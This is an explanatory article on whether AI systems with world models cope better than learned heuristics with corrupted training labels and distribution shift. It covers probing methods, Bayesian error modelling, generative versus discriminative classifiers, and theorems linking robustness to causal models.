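# World Models and Learned Heuristics under Distribution Shift and Corrupted Training Data

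## What a world model is, and what it is compared with

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system's internal representation of an environment, which it uses to predict what will happen or to choose what to do. World models are usually compared with learned heuristics, which are patterns that work on the training data without representing why they work. Many researchers have long expected systems with world models to cope better when some training examples carry wrong answers, when feedback is faulty, or when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training, which is called distribution shift. This expectation is hard to test because people use "world model" to mean several different things and compare world models with several different alternatives.

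### A street map and a memory for turns

Two systems give directions to taxi drivers in the same city. The first has a street map that records the intersections, the streets that join them, and the direction of traffic on each street. It keeps track of where the cab is and searches the map for a route. The second has memorised, from a log of past rides, which turn usually follows which on the way to a given destination. For example, most drivers bound for the station went north after driving two blocks north and one east, so it tells a driver who has just done the same to go north. On an ordinary day the two systems may give identical directions. If the city closes a bridge, the first system deletes that link from its map and searches again. The second has no link to delete, because nothing in it represents the bridge, and it keeps sending cabs there until enough new rides outweigh the old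 ones.

Real systems pick up heuristics of this sort without anyone intending it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and came to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer. Rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photographs, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Relying on rulers raised the network's score, but this heuristic would fail in any clinic that measured every lesion or none.

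The network had no representation of how the photographs came about. The data-generating process is whatever produces the data that a system receives, including the people and instruments that introduce errors. For the taxi log, it includes the streets, the traffic, the drivers' habits, and the clerk who types up the rides and sometimes writes "east" for "west". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define the process just as broadly in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they include people writing with pen and paper, then cameras and digitisation. A world model usually covers less. It represents an environment's states and how they change, so a taxi system could have an excellent world model of the streets without representing the clerk.

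An explicit world model is a separate component, learned or written by hand, that predicts what follows from a state and an action and can be queried on its own. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as two functions. An encoder, zₜ = e(hₜ), turns the history hₜ of observations and past actions into an internal state zₜ. A predictor, p(zₜ₊₁, rₜ, … | zₜ, aₜ), takes that state and an action aₜ and gives a probability distribution over the next state, the reward and some other quantities. For the taxi, zₜ might be a particular corner and aₜ the instruction "turn east", and the model would predict the next corner and the minutes needed to get there.

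An implicit world model forms inside a network whose training asked only for the next item in a sequence or the next action, so nobody knows in advance where it is or whether it exists. Li and colleagues offer a definition that experimenters can check. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data that an observer records from it, and f₁ the first part of the network, which turns data into internal activations. The network contains a world model if there are a simple function g on the activations and a simple description φ of the world such that

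g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In the taxi case, φ(w) is the corner where the cab is, and g reads that corner off the activations. Both functions have to be simple, because a complex enough g could work out the corner from a raw record of turns even if the network had not. The definition covers only the current state, not how actions change it, so a network could satisfy it and still lack what a planner needs.

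World models and heuristics differ by degree. Mitchell reports a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models by the questions they can answer. The lowest level is a lookup table of memorised answers. The next is a static map, followed by an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets, which shows where they will be tomorrow), and then a simulator that can also show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. For taxis, the scale would run from a table of stored routes to a traffic simulation that could predict the effect of a new toll.

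One network can also contain both a world model and heuristics, with the heuristics producing the model. OthelloGPT is a small network trained on 20 million simulated games of the board game Othello to output a legal next move. Its activations encode the state of the board, although it received only lists of moves. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how a group of student researchers found that the network computes this board state through many narrow rules. For example, one neuron roughly implements the rule that if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just taken A4, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as "yours". Individual rules sometimes fail or contradict one another, but their sum is almost always right. Mitchell suspects that people also mix world models and heuristics.

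### Expectations and doubts

The claim that a model of the world brings safety goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which defined a model as something with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations as tides do. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the outside world and its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and meet emergencies "in a much fuller, safer, and more competent manner". Craik added that every working model is bound to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it models.

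Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, brought the idea into current AI research with a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which proposes an agent with the world model as a separate module. LeCun offers two hypotheses about robustness, without experiments. The first, which concerns distribution shift, is that world models let people and animals avoid dangerous mistakes in situations they have never met. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but still expects a skid. The second, which concerns bad data, is that world models let animals dismiss interpretations of an ambiguous sight or sound that do not fit the model. Evidence for one hypothesis need not carry over to the other.

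Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models by the late 1980s, arguing that explicit representations get in the way and that the world is its own best model.

Mitchell questions whether the term "world model" is clear enough to test, though she accepts that people use internal models of causes to reason about unfamiliar situations. In her *Science* column *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (2023), she calls the term "not rigorously defined" and asks researchers to state first which questions a given model should answer, how much work it takes to extract the answers, and how far the model should help in new situations. More recently, according to Jiang's Chinese-language article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), she worried that "world model" was becoming a label for everything that current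 AI lacks.

Surveys of the field support her view. *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition and noted that the label now covers video generators that do not model actions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) distinguishes a narrow definition, in which a world model predicts the results of actions, from a broad one that includes anything able to predict or generate future states. The narrow definition is the relevant one for a taxi that has to get round a closed bridge, because the driver needs to know where a left turn leads, and a realistic video of the next street does not show that.

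### Three comparisons under one name

The confusion about world models is partly about what a system with one is supposed to outperform. Many experiments compare an agent that has a separate simulator with a direct policy. A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. A direct policy does this in one step, while the other agent runs candidate actions through its explicit world model and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. This is a difference in engineering, and it doesn't determine what either network represents. Li and colleagues mention that researchers found something like maps in the memories of navigation agents with no explicit model. They also point out that a module called a "world model" may not contain one by their definition. The distinction is even less clear when engineers use the simulator only in training, to generate imagined experience.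 Wang and colleagues note that the resulting policy may never query the simulator again but can still retain the simulator's biases.

Comparing internal maps requires two networks of similar design that do the same task, one with a faithful map and one without. Such a pair is hard to obtain because nobody knows how to give a network a map without changing anything else. Experimenters get better or worse maps by changing the training data, the size of the network or the training objective, and any of these changes might affect robustness by itself.

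Learners also differ in whether they have a hypothesis about how errors get into the log or take every entry at face value. This has little to do with having a map. If a log entry takes a cab through a wall, a learner that knows the streets perfectly but has no notion of the clerk who typed the entry can only conclude that the wall has a gap. A crude turn memoriser that also tallied who typed which entry could find that one clerk's turns rarely agree with anyone else's and give them less weight, without representing any streets. An experiment on simulators therefore leaves open whether a model of errors helps, and vice versa.

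### Four ways to look for a world model

A linear probe is a simple classifier, restricted to weighted sums, that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some fact about the world, such as the corner where the cab stands. If it succeeds on rides it has not seen, the activations contain that fact in a form that is easy to read. Linear probes did poorly in the first study of OthelloGPT, and only a more powerful nonlinear probe reached about 98 per cent accuracy on the board state. Mitchell found this unconvincing because a probe that powerful might have worked out the board itself from an encoded list of moves. Neel Nanda and collaborators then trained linear probes to predict "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and these reached 99.5 per cent. A linear probe can therefore miss a representation of the board that the network does have if researchers train it to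 predict the wrong features.

A probe can also find a map that the model doesn't use, if the output depends on some other part of the activations. The information in the map may also have been easy to read from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding one inside a language model does not show that the network learned it. Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function recovers it from the raw input.

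Editing activations tests whether the network uses the map. The researcher replaces the code for one corner with the code for another and checks whether the next turn suits the new corner. Li and colleagues give an older example, a network for predicting the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network produced negative reviews when researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. An effect like this shows that the network uses the encoding for that output, though it may also rely heavily on heuristics. If an edit has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the encoding. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, several layers can read and write the same information, so editing one of them may not be enough.

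We can check whether a system behaves consistently without looking inside it. If two routes end at the same corner, a system with a map should permit the same next turns after either. But a large enough lookup table could also pass this test. Li and colleagues observe that a table of move sequences can predict every position in tic-tac-toe, and it seems unhelpful to say that such a table models the game. A system that fails the test may still have a world model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a faithful street map inside a taxi network whose erratic routes had suggested an incoherent one.

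The last approach is to see how a network extrapolates from a little new data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe. In taxi terms, the researcher gives every corner a label of 0 or 1 at random, trains the network briefly on a few rides with the label of the corner where each ends, and records its labels for new rides. The procedure repeats with many random labellings. If the network extrapolates by corner, two rides that end at the same corner should get the same label, and two that end at different corners should often get different ones. Writing m(x) for the network's label and φ(x) for the true corner, the two scores are

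P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)) and P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 gets full marks on agreement and none on difference.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the idea on physics. Their network predicted planetary orbits accurately, even in new solar systems. When they trained it further on the forces acting on planets, its predictions followed a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between slices of the data. This is strong evidence that the network had no usable Newtonian model, but weaker evidence that it had no such model at all, because a network can contain a map that brief further training doesn't use. On Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that networks extrapolated according to the set of legal next moves instead of the whole board, and Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping alongside a real map. The scores also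 depend on the researcher assuming the right states in advance.

### Kinds of trouble

Wrong answers in training data are called label noise, and their effect depends largely on whether they follow a rule. Random errors cannot be predicted from the question. Suppose that on 60 of 100 rides past the same corner, the clerk's finger slips and lands on each of the three wrong directions equally often. The correct direction is still recorded 40 times, against 20 for each wrong one, and more rides make that lead clearer. Consistent errors follow a rule that a system can learn. If the clerk swaps east and west on every ride that starts south of the river, a larger log makes the swap easier to learn, and a system that fits the log as closely as possible will reproduce it.

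Faulty rewards distort the score an agent learns from, and an accurate world model doesn't correct this. For example, if a taxi meter stops running in tunnels, a planner that relies on the meter will treat every tunnel as a short cut, and a good street map will help it find more tunnels. Wang and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which the search for the best action tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

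Some data contradict what the system has already learned. For example, after years of southbound rides over the bridge, the log shows one going north, which could be a recording error or a real change. A natural measure of the conflict is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what it then observed. An observation with an even chance has a surprisal of one bit, and one with a chance of one in a thousand has about ten bits. High surprisal marks the entry as unusual but cannot by itself distinguish an error from a real change.

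Distribution shift can change how things look or how they work. If the taxi company replaces street names in its records with numerical codes, the map is still accurate, but the system can no longer match records to places on it. If the city reverses a one-way street, the records look the same as before, but the same turn now has a different result and one part of the map is wrong. The system has to relearn how to read the records after a change in appearance, and how the streets run after a change in dynamics. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

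### Measuring recovery

Recovery means keeping or regaining correct behaviour after corrupted data or a shift. The most common measure is the accuracy kept, which compares performance on correct test answers with and without the corruption or shift. Systems can rank differently depending on whether an experiment reports final accuracy or the loss of accuracy. A system that drops from 99 to 80 per cent ends above one that drops from 82 to 78, but it has lost almost five times as much.

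Researchers measure speed of relearning by counting the new examples, or steps in the environment, that a system needs to return to its former performance. Some add up regret instead, which is how much worse a policy does than the best possible one. In the taxi example, total regret is the minutes lost on all rides between the closing of the bridge and the day the directions are good again.

"Errors rejected during training" is the share of wrong training examples for which the trained system gives the true answer. If the clerk made 1,000 mistakes and the system gives the right turn in 700 of those cases, repeats the mistake in 200 and gives a different wrong answer in 100, the share is 70 per cent. This measure can conflict with speed of relearning, because a system that discounts odd entries will discard both the clerk's mistakes and the first few reports that the bridge has closed.

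## How modelling the source of the data helps a learner discount errors

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, shows how much a learner gains from having a hypothesis about the errors in its data.

### One wrong sum among twenty-one

For a hypothesis H and data D, Bayes' rule is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior, the probability the learner gave H before seeing the data. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of getting exactly these data if H is true. P(H | D) is the posterior, the probability the learner gives H after seeing the data. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so the learner can compare two hypotheses by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood.

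Suppose a learner sees sums of one-digit numbers labelled with the last digit of the answer, so 8 + 5 is labelled 3. Twenty examples fit addition, but in the next, 6 + 7 is labelled 4 instead of 3. The learner considers three hypotheses about where the labels come from.

| Hypothesis | Probability of each label that fits | Probability of the label that doesn't | Likelihood of all 21 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
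| Addition, no errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition, but one of the nine other digits, picked at random, replaces 5% of labels | 0.95 | 0.05/9 | 0.95²⁰ × 0.05/9 ≈ 0.002 |
| Arbitrary answers, all ten digits equally likely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1²¹ |

The wrong label rules out addition without errors, however strongly the learner believed in it. Suppose the priors were 90 per cent for addition without errors, 9 per cent for addition with random errors, and 1 per cent for arbitrary answers. After 20 examples, the probability of addition without errors is about 97 per cent. The wrong label on the 21st example reduces it to zero, and addition with random errors then has nearly all the probability. The learner therefore still answers 3 for 6 + 7, although the only label it saw for that sum was 4.

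The odd label is more probable if the answers are arbitrary, with a surprisal of 3.3 bits, than under addition with random errors, where its surprisal is 7.5 bits. But each of the other twenty labels also has a surprisal of 3.3 bits if the answers are arbitrary, compared with 0.07 bits under addition with random errors. The total is about 70 bits for arbitrary answers and 9 bits for addition with random errors.

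A learner that considered only error-free addition and arbitrary answers would be left with arbitrary answers after the 21st label, and could predict nothing about the next sum. It understands addition as well as the other learner and lacks only a hypothesis about errors. That hypothesis doesn't have to specify the error rate. If the learner treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the likelihood of the 21 labels is 1/4158. This is about eight times lower than with the rate fixed at 5 per cent, but still far above 0.1²¹, the likelihood under arbitrary answers.

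Engineers can build such a hypothesis into a neural network. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) does so for a generator, a network that produces an image to match a given label, and a discriminator, which tries to tell the generator's labelled images from real ones. If some real images carry wrong labels, ordinary training teaches the generator to copy the mistakes. The paper's method randomly corrupts the labels of the generated images, following the same pattern as in the real data, before the discriminator sees them. The generator can then match the real data only by producing images that fit their original labels. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, a version that had to learn the pattern of corruption did nearly as well as one that was given it.

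### Errors that follow a rule

Suppose the learner sees more sums until it has five wrong labels, each exactly one too high, such as 4 for 6 + 7 and 8 for 2 + 5. A new hypothesis is that 5 per cent of the labels come from a second source that always gives an answer one too high. Under this hypothesis each wrong label has a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.05/9 under random error. Labels that fit addition have the same probability under both hypotheses, so they don't affect the comparison. Each wrong label is therefore nine times as probable under the second-source hypothesis, and all five together are 9⁵ = 59,049 times as probable.

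Even if a learner starts out considering random error 1,000 times more likely than the second source, the odds for random error fall to 111 to 1 after one wrong label, 12 to 1 after two and 1.4 to 1 after three. After five, the odds are 59 to 1 in favour of the second source. A learner that had not singled out "add one more" beforehand would need slightly more evidence. If it considered all nine rules of the form "add k more" equally likely, the first wrong label would only identify k, and the remaining four would favour a second source by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1.

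The learner now knows the second rule. For 4 + 4 it expects the label 8 in about 95 per cent of cases and 9 in nearly all the rest, and it could imitate either source on sums it has never seen. Researchers have since trained neural networks on random and on consistent errors to test whether the networks treat the two as differently as this ideal learner does.

But the learner cannot tell from the data alone which source is right. "Addition is correct and 5 per cent of labels are wrong" and "adding one more is correct and 95 per cent of labels are wrong" give every possible set of labels the same probability. The learner prefers addition only because it assumed from the start that errors are in the minority. That assumption doesn't help if the two sources are equally common. Each label then has a probability of one half whichever source is right, so the posterior equals the prior however many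 examples the learner sees.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same obstacle for estimation in general, and two ways around it. The first is for the learner to return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. This is possible even when most of the data are bad, provided the real data are not spread too widely, because bad data that resemble the good do little harm and bad data that differ sharply form a separate cluster. The second is to use a few verified examples to choose from the list. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and in the case of the sums one is enough.

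Knowing which source each example came from also helps. The algorithm in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) takes data grouped by source, along with a small clean reference set. In experiments, it learned successfully even when more than half of the data were corrupted or uninformative.

### When the true process is not on the list

The learner of sums did well because one of its hypotheses was true, or nearly so. A set of hypotheses is misspecified when none of them is the process that produced the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the subject, treats this as the normal situation in practice and warns that collecting more data generally doesn't fix it. Under standard conditions, Bayes' rule settles on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprisal from predicting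 with the hypothesis instead of the true process. Surprisal has no upper limit, so a few observations to which a hypothesis gives almost no probability can determine which hypothesis is closest. Addition without errors is the extreme case, since a single label ruled it out.

A learner whose hypotheses are all wrong can also become very sure of one of them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a learner who believes that a fair coin lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time. Each head in excess of the tails adds two bits of evidence for 80 per cent. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the learner favours 80 per cent by about a million to one, though both hypotheses are equally wrong. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

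Their main experiment shows that trouble can arise even when the best available hypothesis gives the right predictions. The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 input variables, only four of which mattered. The learner weighed 51 models, which used from 0 to 50 of the variables and all assumed that Y scatters around its predicted value by the same amount everywhere. But about half of the data points had no scatter. Their inputs were all exactly zero and so was Y, as the correct formula predicts. The other half scattered more widely to compensate.

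With these "easy" points in the data, the four-variable model still gave the best predictions of any model the learner considered. But as data came in, Bayes' rule shifted probability to models with more and more variables. Over the first 100 points, the learner had about three times the lowest achievable squared error and overestimated its own accuracy. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and later still when it considered up to 100 variables. When Grünwald and van Ommen gave every point the same amount of scatter, the same procedure worked very well.

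This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over hypotheses, and the average can make forecasts that no single hypothesis can. When many complicated formulas agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, their combined forecast is narrow at zero and wide everywhere else. That matches the uneven scatter better than the four-variable model does, so the mixture has low surprisal even though it estimates Y poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to be nasty, and they leave open how often this happens with real data.

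Their repair is to make the learner update more slowly. It raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary rule, and at 0 the learner never moves from its prior. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values for η. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates how badly, on average, a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next observation. It keeps the η with the smallest total. Because SafeBayes scores hypotheses one at a time, a mixture of individually bad hypotheses gets no credit for predicting well as a whole. In the 50-variable experiment, SafeBayes found the right model quickly. It needed about twice as many data points as it did with uniform scatter, which is expected when half of them carry little information.

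Slower updating makes the learner slower to notice real patterns as well as false ones. With η at one half, the five wrong labels that follow a rule favour the second source by 243 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1. Slower updating also can't replace a hypothesis about errors. Addition without errors gives a wrong label zero probability, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so that hypothesis stays ruled out.

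Later work has narrowed the case for the repair. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) tests SafeBayes on a misspecified model for yes-or-no outcomes. SafeBayes set η to between 0.95 and 0.99 on average, barely changing the ordinary rule. Its intervals, meant to contain the correct value 95 per cent of the time, did so about 80 per cent of the time with 100 observations and about 60 per cent with 400. A rival method that sets η by checking such intervals stayed close to 95 per cent.

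McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that once the posterior has concentrated on one hypothesis, the choice of η makes almost no difference to predictions. It can matter in small samples, but no choice of η corrects forecasts that are badly calibrated because the model is wrong. This is compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's results, because their posterior stayed spread over many models for a long time. Slower updating therefore helps a learner while it is still undecided between hypotheses, but a learner that has settled on a wrong hypothesis needs a better one.

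### Classifiers that model their inputs

Classification is a direct way to test whether modelling the source helps. A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x, and needs only the boundary between the labels. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how inputs with each label tend to look, then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the highest p(x | y) × p(y). It models part of the data-generating process, though it doesn't represent states or actions. In the skin lesion example, a discriminative network can stop learning once it has found the ruler, but a generative one must also model the lesion.

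Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to wrong labels in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly mislabelling a share of the photographs. They then discarded each network's output layer and fitted one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution per class to the network's internal activations. To limit the influence of wrong labels, they fitted each distribution to only the most tightly clustered half or so of the examples in its class.

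With 60 per cent of training labels wrong, a DenseNet's output layer classified 55.4 per cent of correctly labelled test photographs correctly. Classifying with the clouds raised this to 67.7 per cent, and combining clouds from several layers raised it to 75.5. With clean labels, both methods scored about 94 per cent. Both used the same trained network, so the gain from 55.4 to 67.7 comes only from changing the final step. The supporting theorem assumes that wrongly labelled examples scatter more widely than correct ones. This assumption fits random errors better than consistent ones. If every mislabelled cat were labelled "dog", those cats could form a tight cloud of their own.

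Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five standard benchmarks for distribution shift, four of images and one of text. For images, their generative classifier was a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It added noise to a picture, estimated that noise once for each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, a small language model calculated how probable the comment was given each label. The discriminative methods included standard training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts. No model was tuned on the shifted data.

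The hard test was either the group of examples on which a classifier did worst or data from new conditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark and hard test | Standard discriminative: ordinary test | Standard discriminative: hard test | Best discriminative: hard test | Generative: ordinary test | Generative: hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds on an unusual background | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
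| CelebA: hair colour, where few men are blond | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW: satellite images, later years, worst region | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, worst group | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier came first on every hard test, by 46 points on Waterbirds but by only half a point on CelebA. The image models were not well matched in size. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion model also relied on an image encoder trained on other pictures. Replacing that encoder with a simple one fitted only to the benchmark's pictures cut the Waterbirds score from 79.4 to 61.7, which is still far ahead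 of the discriminative networks.

In their cleanest comparison, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the same architecture on CivilComments in two ways. The discriminative classifier, which predicted the label from the comment, scored 91.4 per cent overall and 35.7 per cent on the worst group. The generative classifier, which predicted the comment from the label, scored 79.8 per cent overall and 61.4 per cent on the worst group. Also training the discriminative classifier to predict comments without regard to the label made no difference, so the benefit did not come from extra practice at modelling text. The researchers also measured how strongly each example was still changing the network during training. For comments that the shortcut already handled, this effect quickly faded in the discriminative classifier but persisted in the generative one.

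The generative classifier did worse than discriminative classifiers on the ordinary test for CelebA and, by more than ten points, for CivilComments. It also takes a lot of computation to run, since it needs at least one pass through the network for every possible label, and the diffusion version needs a hundred or more. Another experiment compared linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits one bell curve per label, with logistic regression, a discriminative method. It used artificial data with a true feature, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and many features of pure noise. When the true feature was precise, the generative method ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples. When the true feature was four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and shifted data. The discriminative method also did better whenever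 the noise features were weak, because it then had little to overfit.

Misspecification explains part of this loss. In the artificial data the shortcut takes one of two values, B or −B, so observing it should move the odds by 9 to 1. A bell curve fitted to those values has a mean of 0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², and with plentiful data it moves the odds by about 85 to 1. A precise true feature easily outweighs that, but a highly variable one often can't. Logistic regression can represent the correct 9 to 1 exactly. Statisticians have known a version of this trade-off for decades. *Generative or Discriminative?*, by Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, summarises it for simple linear settings, where generative classifiers need fewer examples to learn but end up with higher error when data are unlimited.

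*Chroma-VAE* had already reported that generative models alone are not enough to prevent shortcut learning. The most direct reply to Li, Kumar and Pathak came from Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon (2026). In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, they objected that linear discriminant analysis can be solved with a formula while logistic regression requires a search, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training objective with that of the method used to optimise it. They used similar artificial data but trained two small neural networks by the same procedure, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440. The discriminative network did better on the worst group at every training set size, and the generative one fell almost to chance as they added noise features. This generative network also described each feature with a single bell curve, although the shortcut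 again formed two clusters per label. The result therefore counts against generative classifiers that model their inputs poorly, but its implications for those that model them well are less clear.

The same team rewrote film reviews in the style of either Shakespeare or Generation Z, so that style predicted whether a review was positive. When style matched sentiment in 90 per cent of the training reviews, the generative classifier, based on GPT-2, and the discriminative one, based on BERT, both scored about 90 per cent overall. On the combination of style and sentiment where each model did worst, BERT scored about 27 per cent and GPT-2 close to zero. The two models differ in design and earlier training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the generative approach.

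On CivilComments the two teams' findings conflict. In the largest models that Kasa and colleagues trained from scratch, the generative classifier scored 36.7 per cent on the worst group and the discriminative one 42.2. The way each team chose which version of a model to keep may explain part of the conflict. Li, Kumar and Pathak used an accuracy that counts toxic and harmless comments equally. Kasa and colleagues used a score weighted by how common each kind is, which favours models that rarely call a comment toxic. Their generative classifier was right on 90 per cent of all comments, ten points more than the other team's. The selection rule can't fully explain the conflict, because Li, Kumar and Pathak also applied theirs to the discriminative model, which still did badly on the worst group.

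Kasa and colleagues also tried a hybrid that learns to predict the whole comment followed by its label, then classifies by predicting the label alone. At the same large size, it reached 54 per cent on the worst group and 92 per cent overall, ahead of both pure approaches. But with GPT-2's standard pretrained weights, its worst-group score was 40.6 per cent, below BERT's 44.8 per cent.

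## Theorems that link robustness to having a world model

The classifier experiments gave some systems a model of their inputs and measured whether this made them more robust. Theorists have also tried to prove the converse, that any system able to cope with enough different conditions must have a model of its environment, even if its designers did not build one in.

An early attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The title overstates the result. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the proof shows only that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. If the same action were best in every state, a controller that ignored the state would count as a model of the system.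 They offer a more precise theorem about agents that have to cope with change.

### Finding where the best decision flips

The environment is modeled as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a set of variables, a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and a table of probabilities P(vᵢ | paᵢ) for each variable Vᵢ given the values paᵢ of its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a known utility function U scores the result. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as setting it to a fixed value. A mixture of interventions applies one of several interventions, each with a given probability.

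Suppose that for every mixture σ of local interventions the agent has a policy π_σ with regret of at most δ:

E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ.

Then, for almost all environments, these policies alone determine an approximate causal network. Its probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ(δ) grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. An agent with no regret gives an exact reconstruction, which covers every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. "Almost all" leaves out finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the outcome scatters but never its average, and so never affects which decision is best. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse. Anyone with a causal model whose probabilities are off by a small ε can calculate policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε.

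A case with two variables shows how the proof works. A dispatcher sends cabs to the station by bridge or by tunnel without seeing the weather or the traffic. The two variables are the weather, which is rainy or dry, and the bridge, which is clear or jammed. A trip over the bridge is worth 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is jammed, and a trip through the tunnel is always worth 0.45. It rains half the time, and the bridge is clear 60 per cent of the time in rain and 90 per cent of the time in dry weather. An investigator knows the values of the trips but none of these probabilities, and can learn about the city only by watching the dispatcher.

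The investigator announces a shift in which someone makes it rain with probability q and otherwise jams the bridge. The bridge is then worth 0.6q on average and the tunnel 0.45, so a perfect dispatcher switches from the tunnel to the bridge as q rises past 0.75. From that switch point, the investigator calculates that the probability of the bridge being clear in rain is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Forcing dry weather instead of rain moves the switch to q = 0.5, which gives 0.9. Since forcing the weather changes the state of the bridge, the causal arrow runs from the weather to the bridge. If the investigator leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise jams the bridge, the switch comes at q = 0.6, so the bridge is clear 75 per cent of the time overall. That is halfway between 60 and 90 per cent, so it must rain half the time.

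The dispatcher's decisions reveal how often it rains, even though no payoff depends directly on rain. The general proof uses the same method, starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and working back through their causes.

An imperfect dispatcher makes the investigator's estimates less precise. With regret of up to 0.03, the switch for rain could come anywhere between q = 0.70 and q = 0.80, and the investigator's estimate could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.64. Halving the regret roughly halves the error. If rain lowered the chance of a clear bridge only from 62 to 60 per cent, the investigator could not tell whether it had any effect, so weak causal links can be missing from the reconstructed graph.

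The theorem also implies a limit on what a dispatcher can learn from training data. A log of past days might show that rain and jams tend to occur together, but this pattern fits a causal arrow in either direction. A dispatcher with low regret under all the shifts would encode the right direction, so no training method can guarantee such a dispatcher from the log alone without an assumption that settles the direction.

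### How much robustness the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes an agent that does well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, and no working system comes close to that. It follows that a dispatcher with no usable causal model must do badly under at least one of these shifts, but that shift may never occur. A system that has memorised turns could cope perfectly well with a wet month. The theorem therefore can't predict which of two systems will do better after one particular change. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less.

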